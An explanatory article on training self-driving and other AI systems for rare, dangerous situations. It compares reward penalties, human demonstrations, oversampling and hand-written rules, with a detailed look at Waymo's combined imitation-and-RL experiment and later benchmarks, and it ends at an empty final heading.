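# Teaching correct behavior in rare, dangerous situations: reward penalties versus human demonstrations

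## Why rare dangers are hard to teach, and four ways of trying

Self-driving cars, robots and chatbots get most of their behavior from training, in which a program adjusts itself over many rounds until its outputs match good examples or earn good scores. Training works best on situations that come up often, but a few situations are very rare and so dangerous that the system has to act correctly the first time. Engineers have four main ways to teach behavior for these situations. They can penalize bad outcomes, supply demonstrations of good behavior, train more often on the dangerous situations, or write the response as a rule.

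On the morning of January 23, 2026, for example, a driverless Waymo taxi hit a child within two blocks of an elementary school in Santa Monica, California. The US road-safety regulator, NHTSA, opened an investigation. Its *Waymo AV striking a child in the area of a school* (2026) describes the child running across the street from behind a double-parked SUV, with other children, a crossing guard and several double-parked vehicles nearby. Waymo said that the child moved "directly into our vehicle's path" and that the car braked from about 17 miles per hour to under 6 before the contact, according to Santa Monica Next's *Waymo Robotaxi Strikes Child Near Santa Monica Elementary School* (2026). The child had minor injuries. KQED's *Waymo Under Federal Investigation After Robotaxi Strikes Child Outside Elementary School* reports that federal records show only one earlier contact between a Waymo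 car and a child.

NHTSA is also looking at whether the car showed appropriate caution beforehand, given the school, the time of day and the children nearby. A good driver slows down there before any child appears, so a method that teaches only the emergency stop leaves out an important part of correct behavior.

### The four methods on a school street

A system's policy is the learned rule that maps what it observes to what it does. The taxi's policy turns sensor readings into steering, braking and acceleration.

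Reinforcement learning (RL) trains a policy by letting it act, usually in a simulator, and making the actions that earned more reward more likely. A reward is a number that scores an outcome, and a penalty is a negative reward. For the school street, engineers might award a point for steady progress and subtract many points for touching a pedestrian. Reward shaping means adjusting the size and form of these rewards to steer what the policy learns. This kind of RL is closed-loop training, meaning that the policy's own actions change what it sees next. If a simulated car brakes late, for example, it ends up closer to the child.

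Imitation learning trains a policy to reproduce demonstrations. A demonstration is a recorded example of correct behavior by a person or a trusted system, such as a careful driver creeping past the double-parked SUV. In the simplest form, behavioral cloning, the policy learns to predict the demonstrator's action in each recorded state. This is open-loop training, because the learner's predictions don't affect the recorded states that follow. For language models and some robot models, imitation learning is usually called supervised fine-tuning (SFT), in which a model already trained on a large general dataset is trained further to reproduce given outputs.

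Oversampling means showing chosen situations in training more often than they occur in the real world. An engineer with forty recordings of children running into the road can show each one to the learner a thousand times, or simulate variations. Oversampling can be combined with either penalties or demonstrations.

A hand-written rule is a response that engineers specify in code, such as "brake fully if a pedestrian is inside the stopping distance" or "stay under 15 miles per hour near a school at drop-off time". For language models the rule is more often a written standard that outputs must meet. Real systems mix all four methods, but rarity makes each less effective in a different way.

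### How large a penalty has to be

Suppose that an action gains 1 point every time and causes harm once in 10,000 times. Passing a double-parked car without slowing down is roughly like this, since it saves a few seconds and almost always goes well. If the penalty for harm is *r* points, the average score of the action is

1 − *r* / 10,000.

The average turns negative only when *r* exceeds 10,000. Even with a penalty of 5,000 and a gain of only 1 point, the average is +0.5, so a learner that maximizes average reward will keep passing at full speed.

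A penalty of that size makes the average hard to measure. Nearly every trial scores 1, and about one in 10,000 scores close to −10,000. The standard deviation, the usual measure of random spread, is *r* times the square root of the probability of harm, which is 10,000 × 0.01, or about 100 points per trial. Averaging over *n* trials reduces the spread of the average to 100/√*n*. To estimate the average to within 0.1 point, taking one standard error as the margin, the learner needs (100 / 0.1)², or a million, trials, and about a hundred of them end in harm.

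Raising the penalty further has a limited effect because the average and the spread both grow with *r*. The ratio of the average to the spread never exceeds 0.01, the square root of the probability. Even with an unlimited penalty, a learner needs about 40,000 trials before the average is two standard errors from zero.

Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua (2016), in *Safe, Multi-Agent, Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Driving*, gave the general form of this argument for maneuvers such as overtaking. If an accident has probability *p* and ordinary outcomes score between −1 and 1, the accident penalty *r* must be far larger than 1/*p*, and the variance of the scores (the square of their spread) grows roughly as *pr*². For the *p* they had in mind, one in a billion, the penalty must be well above a billion points, and the learner drives a billion simulated maneuvers, on average, before its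 first accident. They concluded that no numerical trick fixes this and that the safety part should sit outside the learned policy.

These figures hold only if harm occurs in training at its natural rate. A simulator that stages the dangerous scene raises *p* and makes the penalty far easier to learn from, but its designers again have to decide which scenes to stage.

### Forgetting a danger by avoiding it

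A learner can forget a penalty it has already learned. *Combating Reinforcement Learning's Sisyphean Curse with Intrinsic Fear* (Lipton, Azizzadenesheli and colleagues, 2016) examines this problem in deep Q-networks (DQNs), neural networks that estimate how much total reward each available action will lead to. A DQN typically trains on a buffer of recent experience. While the learner still crashes, the buffer contains crashes, and the estimates for dangerous actions stay low. Once the learner becomes good at avoiding the danger, the old crashes drop out of the buffer. The estimates for dangerous states are then no longer corrected, and they drift as the network trains on other experience, until the learner returns to those states and crashes again. A large penalty does not prevent this, since it affects training only while examples of it remain in the data. Keeping all past experience only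 slows the forgetting, because dangerous states become an ever smaller share of the data.

Their demonstration is a game simple enough to solve on paper. The player stands on a hill at a position between 0 and 1, steps 0.01 to the left or right each turn with some random noise, and earns more reward higher up. The top is at the right, and one step too far goes over the edge. The best policy is to move right when below a threshold position and left when above it. A DQN quickly learned a good policy, but with continued training it collapsed into always moving right.

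The remedy, which Lipton and colleagues call intrinsic fear, adds a second network that estimates the probability of catastrophe within a set number of steps. This network trains on equal numbers of danger states and safe states, and the danger states stay in its memory permanently. The estimated probability, times a constant, is subtracted from the value that the learner assigns to reaching a state. On the hill, every learner with intrinsic fear stopped falling off within 14 runs. When the task was balancing a pole on a cart, a warning five steps ahead came too late to correct course, so the researchers extended it to twenty. On the Atari game Seaquest, the modified learner scored higher but died about as often as the original.

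These are toy problems, and each catastrophe had to happen during training before the second network could learn to predict it. The supporting mathematics also assumes that the best policy rarely enters a danger state. This assumption holds for the edge of a cliff but less well for a school street, which a taxi has to drive down with children a few steps from its path.

### Reward shaping in the strict sense

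Intrinsic fear adds a term to the reward, and any such addition may change which policy is best. Lecture slides from Brown University (2024) give an example. A designer wants a learner to ride a bicycle to a destination and adds a bonus for staying balanced. The bonuses can add up to more than the reward for arriving, in which case the learner rides in circles.

Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, found the form of addition that avoids this. Assign to every state *s* a number Φ(*s*), its potential, which can be any guess at how promising the state is. When the learner moves from state *s* to state *s′*, add to its reward

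*F*(*s*, *s′*) = γΦ(*s′*) − Φ(*s*),

where γ is the discount factor, a number up to 1 that makes later rewards count for less. This is potential-based shaping, and it guarantees that the policy that was best before the addition is still best after it. The reason is that the terms cancel along any path. Each state's potential comes in with a plus sign on arrival and goes out with a minus sign on departure, and over a whole run only the potential of the starting state remains (with the potential at the end set to zero). No choice of actions can change that remainder, so it cannot favor one policy over another. With γ at 1, a bicycle that rides a full circle collects exactly zero. Ng, Harada and Russell also proved a converse: any other kind of addition can make a worse policy come out best, unless one assumes more about the environment.

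Wiewiora, in *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent*, proved that a learner with potential-based shaping makes the same updates as one that starts with better estimates, taken from the potential. Shaping can therefore help a car learn sooner that driving fast beside a parked van is bad. But if passing at full speed earns the highest average under the original reward, it still does with potential-based shaping. To change that, a designer has to change the reward itself and give up the guarantee, for example by tuning a collision penalty. *Benchmarking Potential Based Rewards*, a study of a running humanoid robot, reports that most successful RL in robotics also uses reward changes without the guarantee.

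### Demonstrations: few examples, and errors that compound

A single recording of a driver braking for a child shows a learner the right response, without the repeated injuries that learning from penalties would require. But someone has to have recorded it. If a hazard occurs on average once in a million miles, 500,000 miles of recorded driving has about a 60 percent chance of containing no example. Examples are even scarcer when the recorded drivers are careful, because they rarely get into the situations a learner needs to see someone escape.

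Even when the demonstrations include an example of a rare danger, ordinary training gives it little weight. Behavioral cloning reduces the average disagreement with the demonstrator, and a situation that makes up one millionth of the data adds at most one millionth to that average, even if the policy gets it wrong every time. The basic method also counts every disagreement equally, so failing to brake for a child counts the same as failing to brake on an empty road.

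One mistake can also lead to others. Ross and Bagnell (2010), in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, showed that an imitator's errors can grow with the square of the length of the task. Suppose the imitator makes a mistake with probability *e* per step, measured on the states that the demonstrator visited. If mistakes didn't affect later steps, a task of *T* steps would produce about *eT* mistakes. But a mistake can take the imitator into states that no demonstration covers, where its error rate could be anything. In the worst case, it gets every remaining step wrong. The first mistake falls on any given step with a probability of roughly *e* and can spoil up to *T* steps after it, so the total over all *T* steps is on the order of *eT*². For a car that makes ten decisions a second, ten seconds of driving is 100 steps. With an error rate of one in a thousand, the expected number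 of mistakes would be 0.1 if they didn't affect later steps, but could be on the order of 10 in the worst case.

Quadratic growth is a worst case, but Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, point to real examples where it occurs. They also show that if the expert corrects the learner in the states the learner itself reaches, the growth falls to roughly linear wherever the expert can recover quickly from a mistake.

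Without such corrections, how quickly errors compound depends on the kind of action. For discrete choices, such as the next word in a sentence, theory shows that errors grow at most polynomially with the length of the task, and with a suitable training objective the length may not matter at all. For continuous actions, such as steering, Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie (2025) proved in *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous* that the error can grow exponentially with the number of steps, even in a stable system that damps small disturbances by itself. The result covers any method that learns only from the expert's recordings and produces a smooth, deterministic policy. In their simulations, policies that commit to several actions at a time did much better, and so did diffusion policies, which generate actions by a randomized process. They also found that plain behavioral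 cloning can suffice if the expert's recordings spread widely enough over the possible states.

This last condition matters a good deal for rare dangers. A car can create a rare danger by drifting half a meter toward a row of parked vehicles, and recordings of good driving contain few cars in that position.

### What the authors of a rule can foresee

A rule needs no data. If the people who wrote it anticipated the case and the sensors detect it, the response is available the first time the case occurs, which none of the learning methods can guarantee. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues built their proposal around this advantage. The learned part of their policy chooses "desires" such as a target speed, a position in the lane, and which vehicles to give way to. A non-learning planner then searches for the path that best fits those desires while obeying hard constraints, which forbid the path from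 leaving the roadway or coming close to another vehicle's predicted position at about the same time. They tried the design on a difficult merge in simulation, with a policy that started from imitation and improved through RL, and they describe the result as a demonstration rather than a reproducible experiment.

The constraint is only as reliable as the predictions it depends on. The car can't predict the path of a child behind an SUV until it detects the child, and by then the car may be too close for any permitted maneuver. Engineers can add rules for streets with parked vehicles and for schools at drop-off time, but someone has to think of each rule first. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues expected that handling every driving case by hand would produce too simple a policy, so they left negotiating with other drivers to the learned part.

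Rules also have exceptions. *Scalable End-to-End Autonomous Vehicle Testing via Rare-event Simulation* (2018) describes a car waiting at a red light while an out-of-control truck approaches from behind. Running the light would avoid the collision but break the law. Whether that is correct depends on whom it endangers and whether the specification happens to forbid it outright. An engineer can add an exception for trucks approaching from behind, but the list of exceptions is as open-ended as the list of dangers.

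### Knowing what to sample

Oversampling seems a natural answer to rarity, and there is a good mathematical reason for it. Liu and Feng (2022), in *"Curse of rarity" for autonomous vehicles*, considered how a neural network learns from a batch of driving data. Training uses the batch to estimate the gradient, the direction in which a small change to the network would improve its average score. Ordinary driving carries almost no information about how to avoid a crash, but each ordinary sample still adds noise to the estimate. Under a simplifying assumption, they showed that the variance of the estimate is at least 1/ρ times what it would be if only the critical samples counted, where ρ is the share of critical samples, so with one critical sample in a million, the variance is at least a million times as large.

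It is hard to tell which samples are critical. Liu and Feng point out that collecting crashes is not enough. The learner also needs near misses, in which the car avoided the crash, to compare them with. Much of a crash recording is also uninformative. The car may have driven safely for a minute before things began to go wrong, and training harder on that minute teaches nothing about crashes. Even when the team already knows about an event, somebody has to find the few seconds that mattered.

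Lipton and colleagues found a related limit when they tried replaying the catastrophic states more often, as a simpler way to prevent forgetting. This did no better than the ordinary DQN. They suspected that the learner needed to learn about the danger zone, the steps that lead up to the catastrophe, as well as the catastrophe itself.

Oversampling can also make a policy too cautious. It affects the average in nearly the same way as a larger penalty, and a policy that has seen too many children run out from behind vans may learn to crawl past every van. Liu and Feng make the same point about systems that predict other road users, which become too cautious if they overestimate dangerous behavior and fail without warning if they underestimate it.

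### Three grades of novelty

A tail case is a situation that a system rarely encounters. Researchers often report that a method handled tail cases, or that it worked out-of-distribution (OOD), meaning on data that differs from the training data in some stated way. These reports can describe very different achievements, so it helps to separate them into three grades.

The problem is mildest when the rare case appears in training. For example, the recordings contain a few children running out from behind parked vehicles, and the test includes another. The policy has been trained on the right response or received the penalty at least a few times, but so few examples have little influence and are easily forgotten. Oversampling and larger penalties address this directly.

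A new combination of familiar elements is harder to handle. Training included children on sidewalks, double-parked SUVs, and pedestrians crossing in plain view, but never a child coming out from behind an SUV. A case like this, absent from training, is called an unseen tail case. The policy succeeds only if it learned something that carries over, such as the fact that a large parked vehicle can hide a person.

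A new kind of event contains something that was absent from training. For example, a light aircraft might come down on the road ahead when the recordings, the simulator and the rule book include no aircraft. Only a very general habit can help here, such as stopping for anything large and unidentified.

The borders between the grades depend on how finely one describes the scene. Every test is new if described in enough detail, since no two streets are identical, while in a coarse description the aircraft is just another obstacle in the lane. A claim that a policy generalizes therefore means little without a description of what was missing from training. For example, success on a rare case that was present in training is not evidence that the policy can handle the aircraft.

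### How many clean miles a safety claim needs

Rarity gets in the way of testing as well. Kalra and Paddock, in *Driving to Safety*, asked how far self-driving cars must travel to demonstrate that they are safe. If a car gets through any one mile without failure with probability *R*, it gets through *n* miles with probability *Rⁿ*. A clean run of *n* miles therefore supports the claim that the car is at least that reliable with confidence

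*C* = 1 − *Rⁿ*.

Setting *C* at 95 percent and solving for the failure rate gives the rule of thumb that if there are no failures in *n* trials, the failure rate is below about 3/*n*. To show a rate below one failure per 10 million miles, a fleet has to drive 30 million miles without a failure. If it has one failure, it has to drive about 47 million miles in total.

The numbers are worse for deaths. Human drivers in the United States caused about 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles in 2013, and demonstrating a rate that low with 95 percent confidence takes 275 million miles without a death. Kalra and Paddock calculate that a hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would need about twelve and a half years to cover that distance. Measuring the death rate to within 20 percent, rather than only putting an upper limit on it, would take 8.8 billion miles, or some 400 years.

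The formula assumes that the car and the conditions stay the same throughout. Updating the policy partway through weakens the claim, because the earlier miles were driven under a different policy. Staged tests are faster because every trial contains the hazard. For example, 300 runs without a failure, each with a dummy child coming out from behind a van, put the failure rate below about 1 percent. That figure applies only to dummies and vans like the ones on the test track.

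## Adding collision penalties to imitation: Waymo's 100,000-mile experiment

Demonstrations contain few dangerous moments, and penalties alone don't teach a car to drive the way other road users expect. One way to address both weaknesses is to train a single policy on demonstrations and penalties together. *Imitation Is Not Enough* (Lu, Fu and colleagues, 2022) tested this on more than 100,000 miles of driving recorded by Waymo's vehicles in San Francisco. It reported that the combined method had 38 percent fewer failures on the hardest scenes than the better of two imitation methods. That figure depends on which methods and training scenes are compared, and the full results favor the combined method less clearly.

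Cao, Bıyık and colleagues (2020) had earlier combined imitation with RL in *Reinforcement Learning based Control of Imitative Policies for Near-Accident Driving*. They studied situations such as a left turn in which a truck hides an oncoming car. If the oncoming car is slow, the right action is to complete the turn, but if it is slightly faster, the right action is to stop. Learned policies have trouble with such abrupt switches because they tend to treat similar situations similarly. Cao and colleagues used imitation to teach several complete driving styles, such as aggressive and timid, from a few demonstrations of each. They then used RL to train a second policy to choose which style to follow next, with a penalty for every passing moment and an extremely large one for a collision. In two simulators, the combination was safer and more efficient than any single style, and people who compared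 the drives preferred it. But the car could only choose among demonstrated styles, whereas Lu and colleagues used the reward to train steering and acceleration directly.

### The four learners

The simplest learner in the comparison is behavioral cloning, which trains open-loop on the recorded drives.

The second is a closed-loop form of imitation called MGAIL (model-based generative adversarial imitation learning). The policy drives in a simulator, and a second network, the discriminator, learns to distinguish its drives from human ones. The policy trains until the discriminator can no longer do so. "Model-based" means the training procedure uses the simulator's equations to calculate how a small change in steering would change the discriminator's output. Because MGAIL trains in states that the policy reached, it is less prone to the compounding errors of cloning. However, it gets no explicit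 information that collisions are bad and can learn only that human drives rarely contain them.

The third learner is soft actor-critic (SAC), a standard RL method, trained without demonstrations. One network, the critic, estimates the total reward that will follow each action. Another, the actor, learns to choose actions with high estimates, with a bonus for varying its choices so that it keeps exploring.

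The fourth learner, BC-SAC, is the mixture. It adds a cloning term to SAC, so that the policy π is trained to maximize

E[ Σ γᵗ *R*(*sₜ*, *aₜ*) ] + λ · E[ log π(*a* | *s*) ].

The first part is the expected total reward *R* over the policy's own simulated drives, with later rewards discounted by γ. The second part uses the recorded human drives and is larger when the policy gives a high probability to the action *a* that the human took in state *s*. The weight λ sets how much imitation matters relative to reward. In states that resemble the recordings, both parts influence the policy. Once the car has drifted somewhere no human driver went, the second part has no examples to use, and the reward dominates. Lu and colleagues alternated between the two parts, with eight RL updates for every imitation update.

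### Two small penalties

The reward consists of two penalties. The collision penalty depends on *d*, the distance in meters between the car and the nearest other vehicle:

*R*(collision) = min(*d* − 1, 0).

At a distance of one meter or more the penalty is zero. At 40 centimeters it is −0.6, and at contact it is −1. The penalty for leaving the road depends on *e*, the distance to the road edge, which counts as negative while the car is on the road and positive once it is off:

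*R*(off-road) = −1 − *e*, limited to the range from −2 to 0.

A car half a meter inside the road's edge gets −0.5, a car on the edge gets −1, and a car a meter or more off the road gets −2. The total reward is the sum of the two.

These penalties are tiny compared with the thousands or billions of points that rare accidents seemed to require. They can work partly because the car earns no points for progress, so a collision penalty doesn't have to outweigh thousands of small gains from driving fast. Only the imitation term keeps the car moving. The penalties also begin a meter before the accident, which is a loose form of reward shaping, so the learner gets information from near misses, which are far more common than crashes.

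The lack of a progress reward also makes RL alone a weak baseline. SAC used the same reward without the imitation term, so a car that stood still at a safe distance from everything would have received the highest possible score. SAC covered only 71 to 78 percent of the distance the human drivers did, and often swerved and accelerated abruptly. These results are weak evidence of how well RL works with a carefully designed reward, and other researchers have since trained driving policies without any human trajectories.

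Penalties also count for less the further ahead they are. With the discount factor of 0.92 that Lu and colleagues used, a penalty thirty steps ahead counts for only about 8 percent as much as an immediate one. The recordings have 15 frames a second, so if the policy acts once per frame, thirty steps are two seconds. The policy would therefore have to learn mainly from the demonstrations to slow down at the start of a school street, well before any child appears.

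### A classifier that ranks scenes by difficulty

Most driving is uneventful. In *Embedding Synthetic Off-Policy Experience for Autonomous Driving via Zero-Shot Curricula*, Bronstein, Srinivasan and colleagues (2022) inspected a random sample of Waymo's recordings. In about half of the scenes, only the Waymo car was moving. In another quarter, other road users were moving but weren't necessarily close enough to matter. To find the eventful scenes, they built a classifier that predicts how difficult a ten-second scene is.

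The labels came from Waymo's routine simulation testing, in which engineers replay recorded scenes with new versions of the planning software in control and people review the outcomes. Bronstein and colleagues collected 5,600 scenes in which the software caused a collision or near miss and 80,000 in which it did not. They drew each scene as two overhead images, one with the path of the Waymo car and one with the road and everyone else's paths. A network learned to compress these images into a list of numbers by training on a separate task, predicting whether two images belonged to the same scene. A smaller network turned the numbers into a score between 0 and 1. The score ranks scenes but is not a probability of crashing, because collisions are far more common in the training data than in real driving.

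Using several versions of the software was important, since a scene that is hard for one planner may be easy for another. The scores carried over to a new planner that learned by imitation. When trained on the hardest tenth of the scenes, it collided in 1.23 percent of ordinary test scenes, compared with 1.46 percent when trained on all of them. Training on a random tenth gave about the same result as training on everything, so the gain came from the choice of scenes. However, the planner trained only on hard scenes became worse at some easy ones. Starting with an even mix and gradually shifting toward the hard scenes gave the best overall results, reducing total failures, including departures from the route, from 3.33 to 2.92 percent.

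Lu and colleagues used this classifier to build their training sets. "All" has 6.4 million ten-second scenes in their natural proportions. "Top10" has the most difficult tenth of a separate collection (400,000 scenes), and "Top1" has the most difficult hundredth (40,000 scenes). They built test sets the same way. To keep near-copies of training scenes out of the test sets, they put all of a vehicle's drives from a given day into either training or testing.

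### What the full results show

A scene counts as a failure if the car hits something or leaves the road at any point. The table gives failure rates in percent, averaged over three training runs. Route progress is the distance the car covered in the all-scenes test, as a percentage of the distance the human driver covered.

| Trained on | Learner | Hardest 1% | Hardest 10% | Hardest 50% | All scenes | Route progress |
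|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | Cloning | 9.74 | 6.72 | 5.14 | 4.35 | 99.0 |
| All | MGAIL | 7.28 | 4.22 | 3.40 | 2.48 | 99.6 |
| All | SAC | 5.29 | 4.64 | 4.12 | 6.66 | 77.8 |
| All | BC-SAC | 3.72 | 2.88 | 2.64 | 3.35 | 95.3 |
| Top10 | Cloning | 5.79 | 3.45 | 2.71 | 3.64 | 98.1 |
| Top10 | MGAIL | 4.21 | 2.57 | 2.20 | 2.45 | 96.6 |
| Top10 | SAC | 4.33 | 4.11 | 3.66 | 5.60 | 71.1 |
| Top10 | BC-SAC | 2.59 | 2.01 | 1.76 | 2.81 | 87.6 |
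| Top1 | Cloning | 7.66 | 7.84 | 6.63 | 6.85 | 94.1 |
| Top1 | MGAIL | 4.24 | 3.16 | 2.74 | 3.79 | 93.1 |
| Top1 | SAC | 4.15 | 3.87 | 3.46 | 5.98 | 75.6 |
| Top1 | BC-SAC | 3.61 | 2.96 | 2.69 | 3.38 | 75.0 |

On the hardest scenes, MGAIL failed 4.21 percent of the time and the mixture failed 2.59 percent of the time, a 38 percent reduction, when both were trained on Top10. The mixture's failure rate was 55 percent lower than plain cloning's. The test set for the hardest 1 percent has about 1,200 scenes, so MGAIL failed in roughly 51 scenes per run and the mixture in 31. MGAIL's rate also varied a good deal between runs, with a standard deviation of 0.95 percentage points.

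Choosing better training scenes had about as large an effect as adding penalties. Training cloning on Top10 instead of All cut its failure rate on the hardest scenes from 9.74 to 5.79 percent, a 41 percent reduction without any reward. MGAIL improved by a similar proportion. Comparing a mixture of imitation and penalties trained on difficult scenes with cloning trained on all scenes would therefore overstate the effect of the penalties, because much of the improvement would come from scene selection.

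Still, selecting training scenes could not replace the penalties. The mixture, trained on All without any selection, failed in 3.72 percent of the hardest scenes. No other learner had a failure rate that low with any training set, although the difference from the closest, SAC trained on Top1, was within the variation between runs.

Stricter selection of training scenes sometimes made results worse. Cloning failed more often after training on Top1 than on Top10, even on the hardest scenes, where its failure rate rose from 5.79 to 7.66 percent. Lu and colleagues attribute this to the amount of data, since an imitator needs many examples to learn what drivers care about, and Top1 has a tenth as many as Top10. But MGAIL did almost as well on the hardest scenes after training on Top1, which suggests that closed-loop training partly compensates for having fewer examples. The mixture also did worse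 after training on Top1, and its route progress fell to 75 percent, with large differences between runs.

The ranking changes when ordinary driving is included. Over all scenes, after training on Top10, MGAIL failed in 2.45 percent and the mixture in 2.81 percent, a gap about the size of the variation between runs. The gap was wider when both trained on All, at 2.48 against 3.35 percent. MGAIL also drove farther. After training on Top10, it covered 97 percent of the human distance, while the mixture covered 88 percent. The penalties therefore helped where demonstrations were scarce but worsened performance elsewhere, at least with the weights used here.

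The columns are not directly comparable because the all-scenes test comes from a different collection of recordings than the ranked sets. This may explain why the mixture trained on Top10 failed more often over all scenes than on the hardest 1 percent.

### Varying the reward and sorting the failures

Lu and colleagues tried several versions of the reward on a tenth of the Top10 data. The distance-based penalties led to fewer accidents than a yes/no penalty that gave −1 for an accident and 0 otherwise, which fits the argument that a learner needs near misses to compare with crashes. A small safety margin in the formulas worked better than none. Results were best when neither the collision penalty nor the off-road penalty dominated the other, and when neither imitation nor reward dominated.

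The researchers also tried adding a reward for progress. A small reward made the car cover noticeably more distance with little loss of safety, but a large one made performance worse. The slow driving in the main results is therefore partly due to tuning.

Lu and colleagues manually sorted 80 failures from the difficult scenes by type, 40 from MGAIL and 40 from the mixture. MGAIL had clipped another object with its side in 16 of its 40 failures and left the road in 8, compared with 8 and 2 for the mixture. In one scene, MGAIL hit a pedestrian who was getting out of a double-parked car, while the mixture left enough room. The researchers suspect that MGAIL is insensitive to such small contacts because a drive that brushes a pedestrian looks almost the same as a good human drive.

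The mixture strayed into another lane and collided in 7 cases, which MGAIL never did. The reward contains no traffic rules, so the mixture could learn about lanes only through imitation. In 15 of the mixture's 40 failures, another vehicle ran into it, compared with 6 for MGAIL.

Those last collisions are partly a product of the simulator. Every other vehicle and pedestrian replayed its recorded movements and could not react, so if the Waymo car drove more slowly than the human had, a recorded car behind it would drive into it. If the same shares held across the hardest 1 percent of scenes, leaving these collisions out would widen the mixture's lead, to about 1.6 percent against 3.6 percent. But slowing down unexpectedly does cause some accidents on real roads, and a replay can't show how many of these collisions a following driver would have prevented by braking.

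Replaying recorded traffic also limited what the penalties could teach, because the simulation couldn't show how a cyclist responds when a car edges forward or whether a merging driver yields. The recordings all came from San Francisco, and each scene lasted only ten seconds, partly to keep the simulated car from straying too far from the recording. The experiment also used difficulty as a proxy for rarity, so a busy intersection that the software handles badly gets a high difficulty score even if the car crosses it every day, and a very strange scene gets a low score if earlier planners happened to get through it.

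### Adding reward when there is no simulator

Many research groups have recorded drives but no simulator in which to try other actions. In *CoIRL-AD*, Zheng, Yang and colleagues (2026) tried to add RL under these conditions, using nuScenes, a public set of 1,000 urban scenes. Their system proposes several variations of a planned path and checks each against the recorded map and the recorded movements of other road users. The reward for each step is zero if the path hits something. Otherwise it depends on how closely the path imitates the human driver's. To estimate longer-term consequences, the system uses a world model, a network that predicts what the car would perceive next.

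Neither RL alone nor the obvious ways of combining it with imitation improved on imitation. RL alone planned paths that were on average 6.55 meters away from the human's, against 0.66 meters for the imitation baseline. Imitation followed by RL averaged 4.22 meters. The world model had been trained only on competent driving and was too optimistic about the results of strange actions, so RL learned to take actions whose predicted rewards were not real. Adding the two objectives together, as Lu and colleagues had done, avoided these large errors but was no better than imitation.

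Zheng and colleagues reduced the average collision rate from 0.22 to 0.18 percent by keeping two policies, one for imitation and one for RL, and comparing their scores every 100 training steps. If one policy scores moderately higher, the other moves halfway toward it. If the gap is large, the weaker policy becomes a copy of the stronger one.

They also report results on two "long-tail" subsets. The first contains the 124 test cases in which either their system or the baseline planned a collision within three seconds. In these cases the collision rate at three seconds fell from 18.82 to 15.19 percent, a reduction of about a fifth. This adds little to the full-test result, which was also a reduction of about a fifth, because removing all the collision-free cases raises both systems' rates by the same factor. The second subset contains 2,247 cases in which at least one of the systems strayed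 far from the human path. There the average collision rate fell from 0.34 to 0.25 percent, a reduction of 26 percent, compared with 18 percent on the full test. This is modest support for the view that reward helps more in difficult scenes.

The largest gain came in an unfamiliar city. Both systems were trained only on data from Singapore, where people drive on the left, and tested in Boston, where they drive on the right. The baseline's average error was 0.93 meters and the new system's was 0.70. Zheng and colleagues' summary measure, the product of error and collision rate, fell by 77 percent, from 0.64 to 0.15. This implies a collision rate of about 0.7 percent for the baseline and 0.2 percent for the new system. The test was open-loop, so the plans were never carried out, and it covered mostly ordinary driving. The new system also still made some dangerous mistakes. In one example from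 the nuScenes tests, it kept rolling slowly toward crossing pedestrians when it should have stopped.

### Nvidia's Alpamayo models

The chipmaker Nvidia uses a similar sequence for much larger models. *Alpamayo-R1* (2025) describes a model that takes camera video, writes a short explanation of what it sees and why it should act, and then plans a path. It learns first from recorded drives and written explanations, and RL then improves the explanations and makes the planned path agree with them. In closed-loop simulation, the model left the road 35 percent less often and had 25 percent fewer close encounters than a version that only planned paths. Those results are for the full system, not RL alone. The paper credits RL specifically with a 45 percent improvement in the quality of the explanations, as graded by another AI model, and a 37 percent improvement in how well actions matched them.

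Nvidia's *LLM Info* (2026), last updated in August, reports that the closed-loop score on 913 reconstructed scenes rose from 0.73 for the first Alpamayo model to 1.37 for version 1.5 and 1.50 for Alpamayo 2 Super, though the margins of error of the last two scores overlap. Nvidia lists version 1.5 as trained further with RL, but it also has a newer underlying model and accepts navigation instructions, so the increase over the first model can't be attributed to RL alone. On a separate test of written reasoning about unusual scenes, Alpamayo 2 Super scored 0.433 and OpenAI's general-purpose GPT-5.5 scored 0.502. This suggests that driving data is not the only source of useful knowledge about rare events, although explaining an unusual scene is a different skill from driving through it.

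NVIDIA has also released tools for closed-loop RL, and the sample reward in its tutorial closely resembles the 2022 design. It weights progress by 1, collisions by −10, leaving the road by −5, and distance from the recorded human drive by −0.01. The last term serves the same purpose as imitation. NVIDIA's *Taking Alpamayo to New Heights with Driving Foundation Models and Closed-Loop Training* (2026) explains that the simulated traffic reacts to the car, which removes one limitation of the Waymo experiment. The tutorial includes no measurements of how much safer the resulting policy is.

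### Waymo's long-tail benchmark

Waymo has since published *WOD-E2E* (Xu, Lin and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark made only of unusual driving scenes. Automatic rules and a language model narrowed 6.4 million miles of driving to about 0.1 percent, and human reviewers then rejected 70 percent of what remained. The benchmark has 4,021 scenes of 20 seconds each, sorted into 11 types, including cyclists losing control, animals or furniture on the road, and people in uniform directing traffic.

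The scoring uses expert ratings rather than a collision count. For each scene, experts rate three possible paths from 0 to 10, taking off 2 points for a problem with safety, legality or reaction time and 1 point for needless braking or inefficiency. A system gets the rating of the path it matches. Its score falls the further it departs from that path, to a minimum of 4. Xu and colleagues chose this method because simple penalties misjudge some emergencies. A car may have to put two wheels off the road to avoid a falling scooter, and the distance to a flock of birds is hard to define. Both cases are difficult for the penalties in the 2022 experiment, which punish any departure from the road and need a clear outline of every obstacle.

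More demonstrations of rare scenes helped only a little. In Waymo's trials, training a simple model on the benchmark's scenes raised its score from 7.14 to 7.22, about the same gain as giving it more cameras.

Xu and colleagues conclude that RL works when the reward matches what the test measures. In the 2025 competition, Poutine, which used RL with the experts' rating as its reward, scored 7.986, the best result among the entries they describe in detail. AutoVLA, which used RL to reduce its distance from the recorded human path, scored 7.556. HMVLM, a similar system with no RL, scored 7.736. But these systems also differed in training data and in how they reasoned, and Poutine had the advantage of training directly on the test's own measure. Like nuScenes, the benchmark is open-loop, so it tests whether a system can plan a good path from one moment, but not whether it could have driven out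 of a dangerous situation.

### How new the test scenes were

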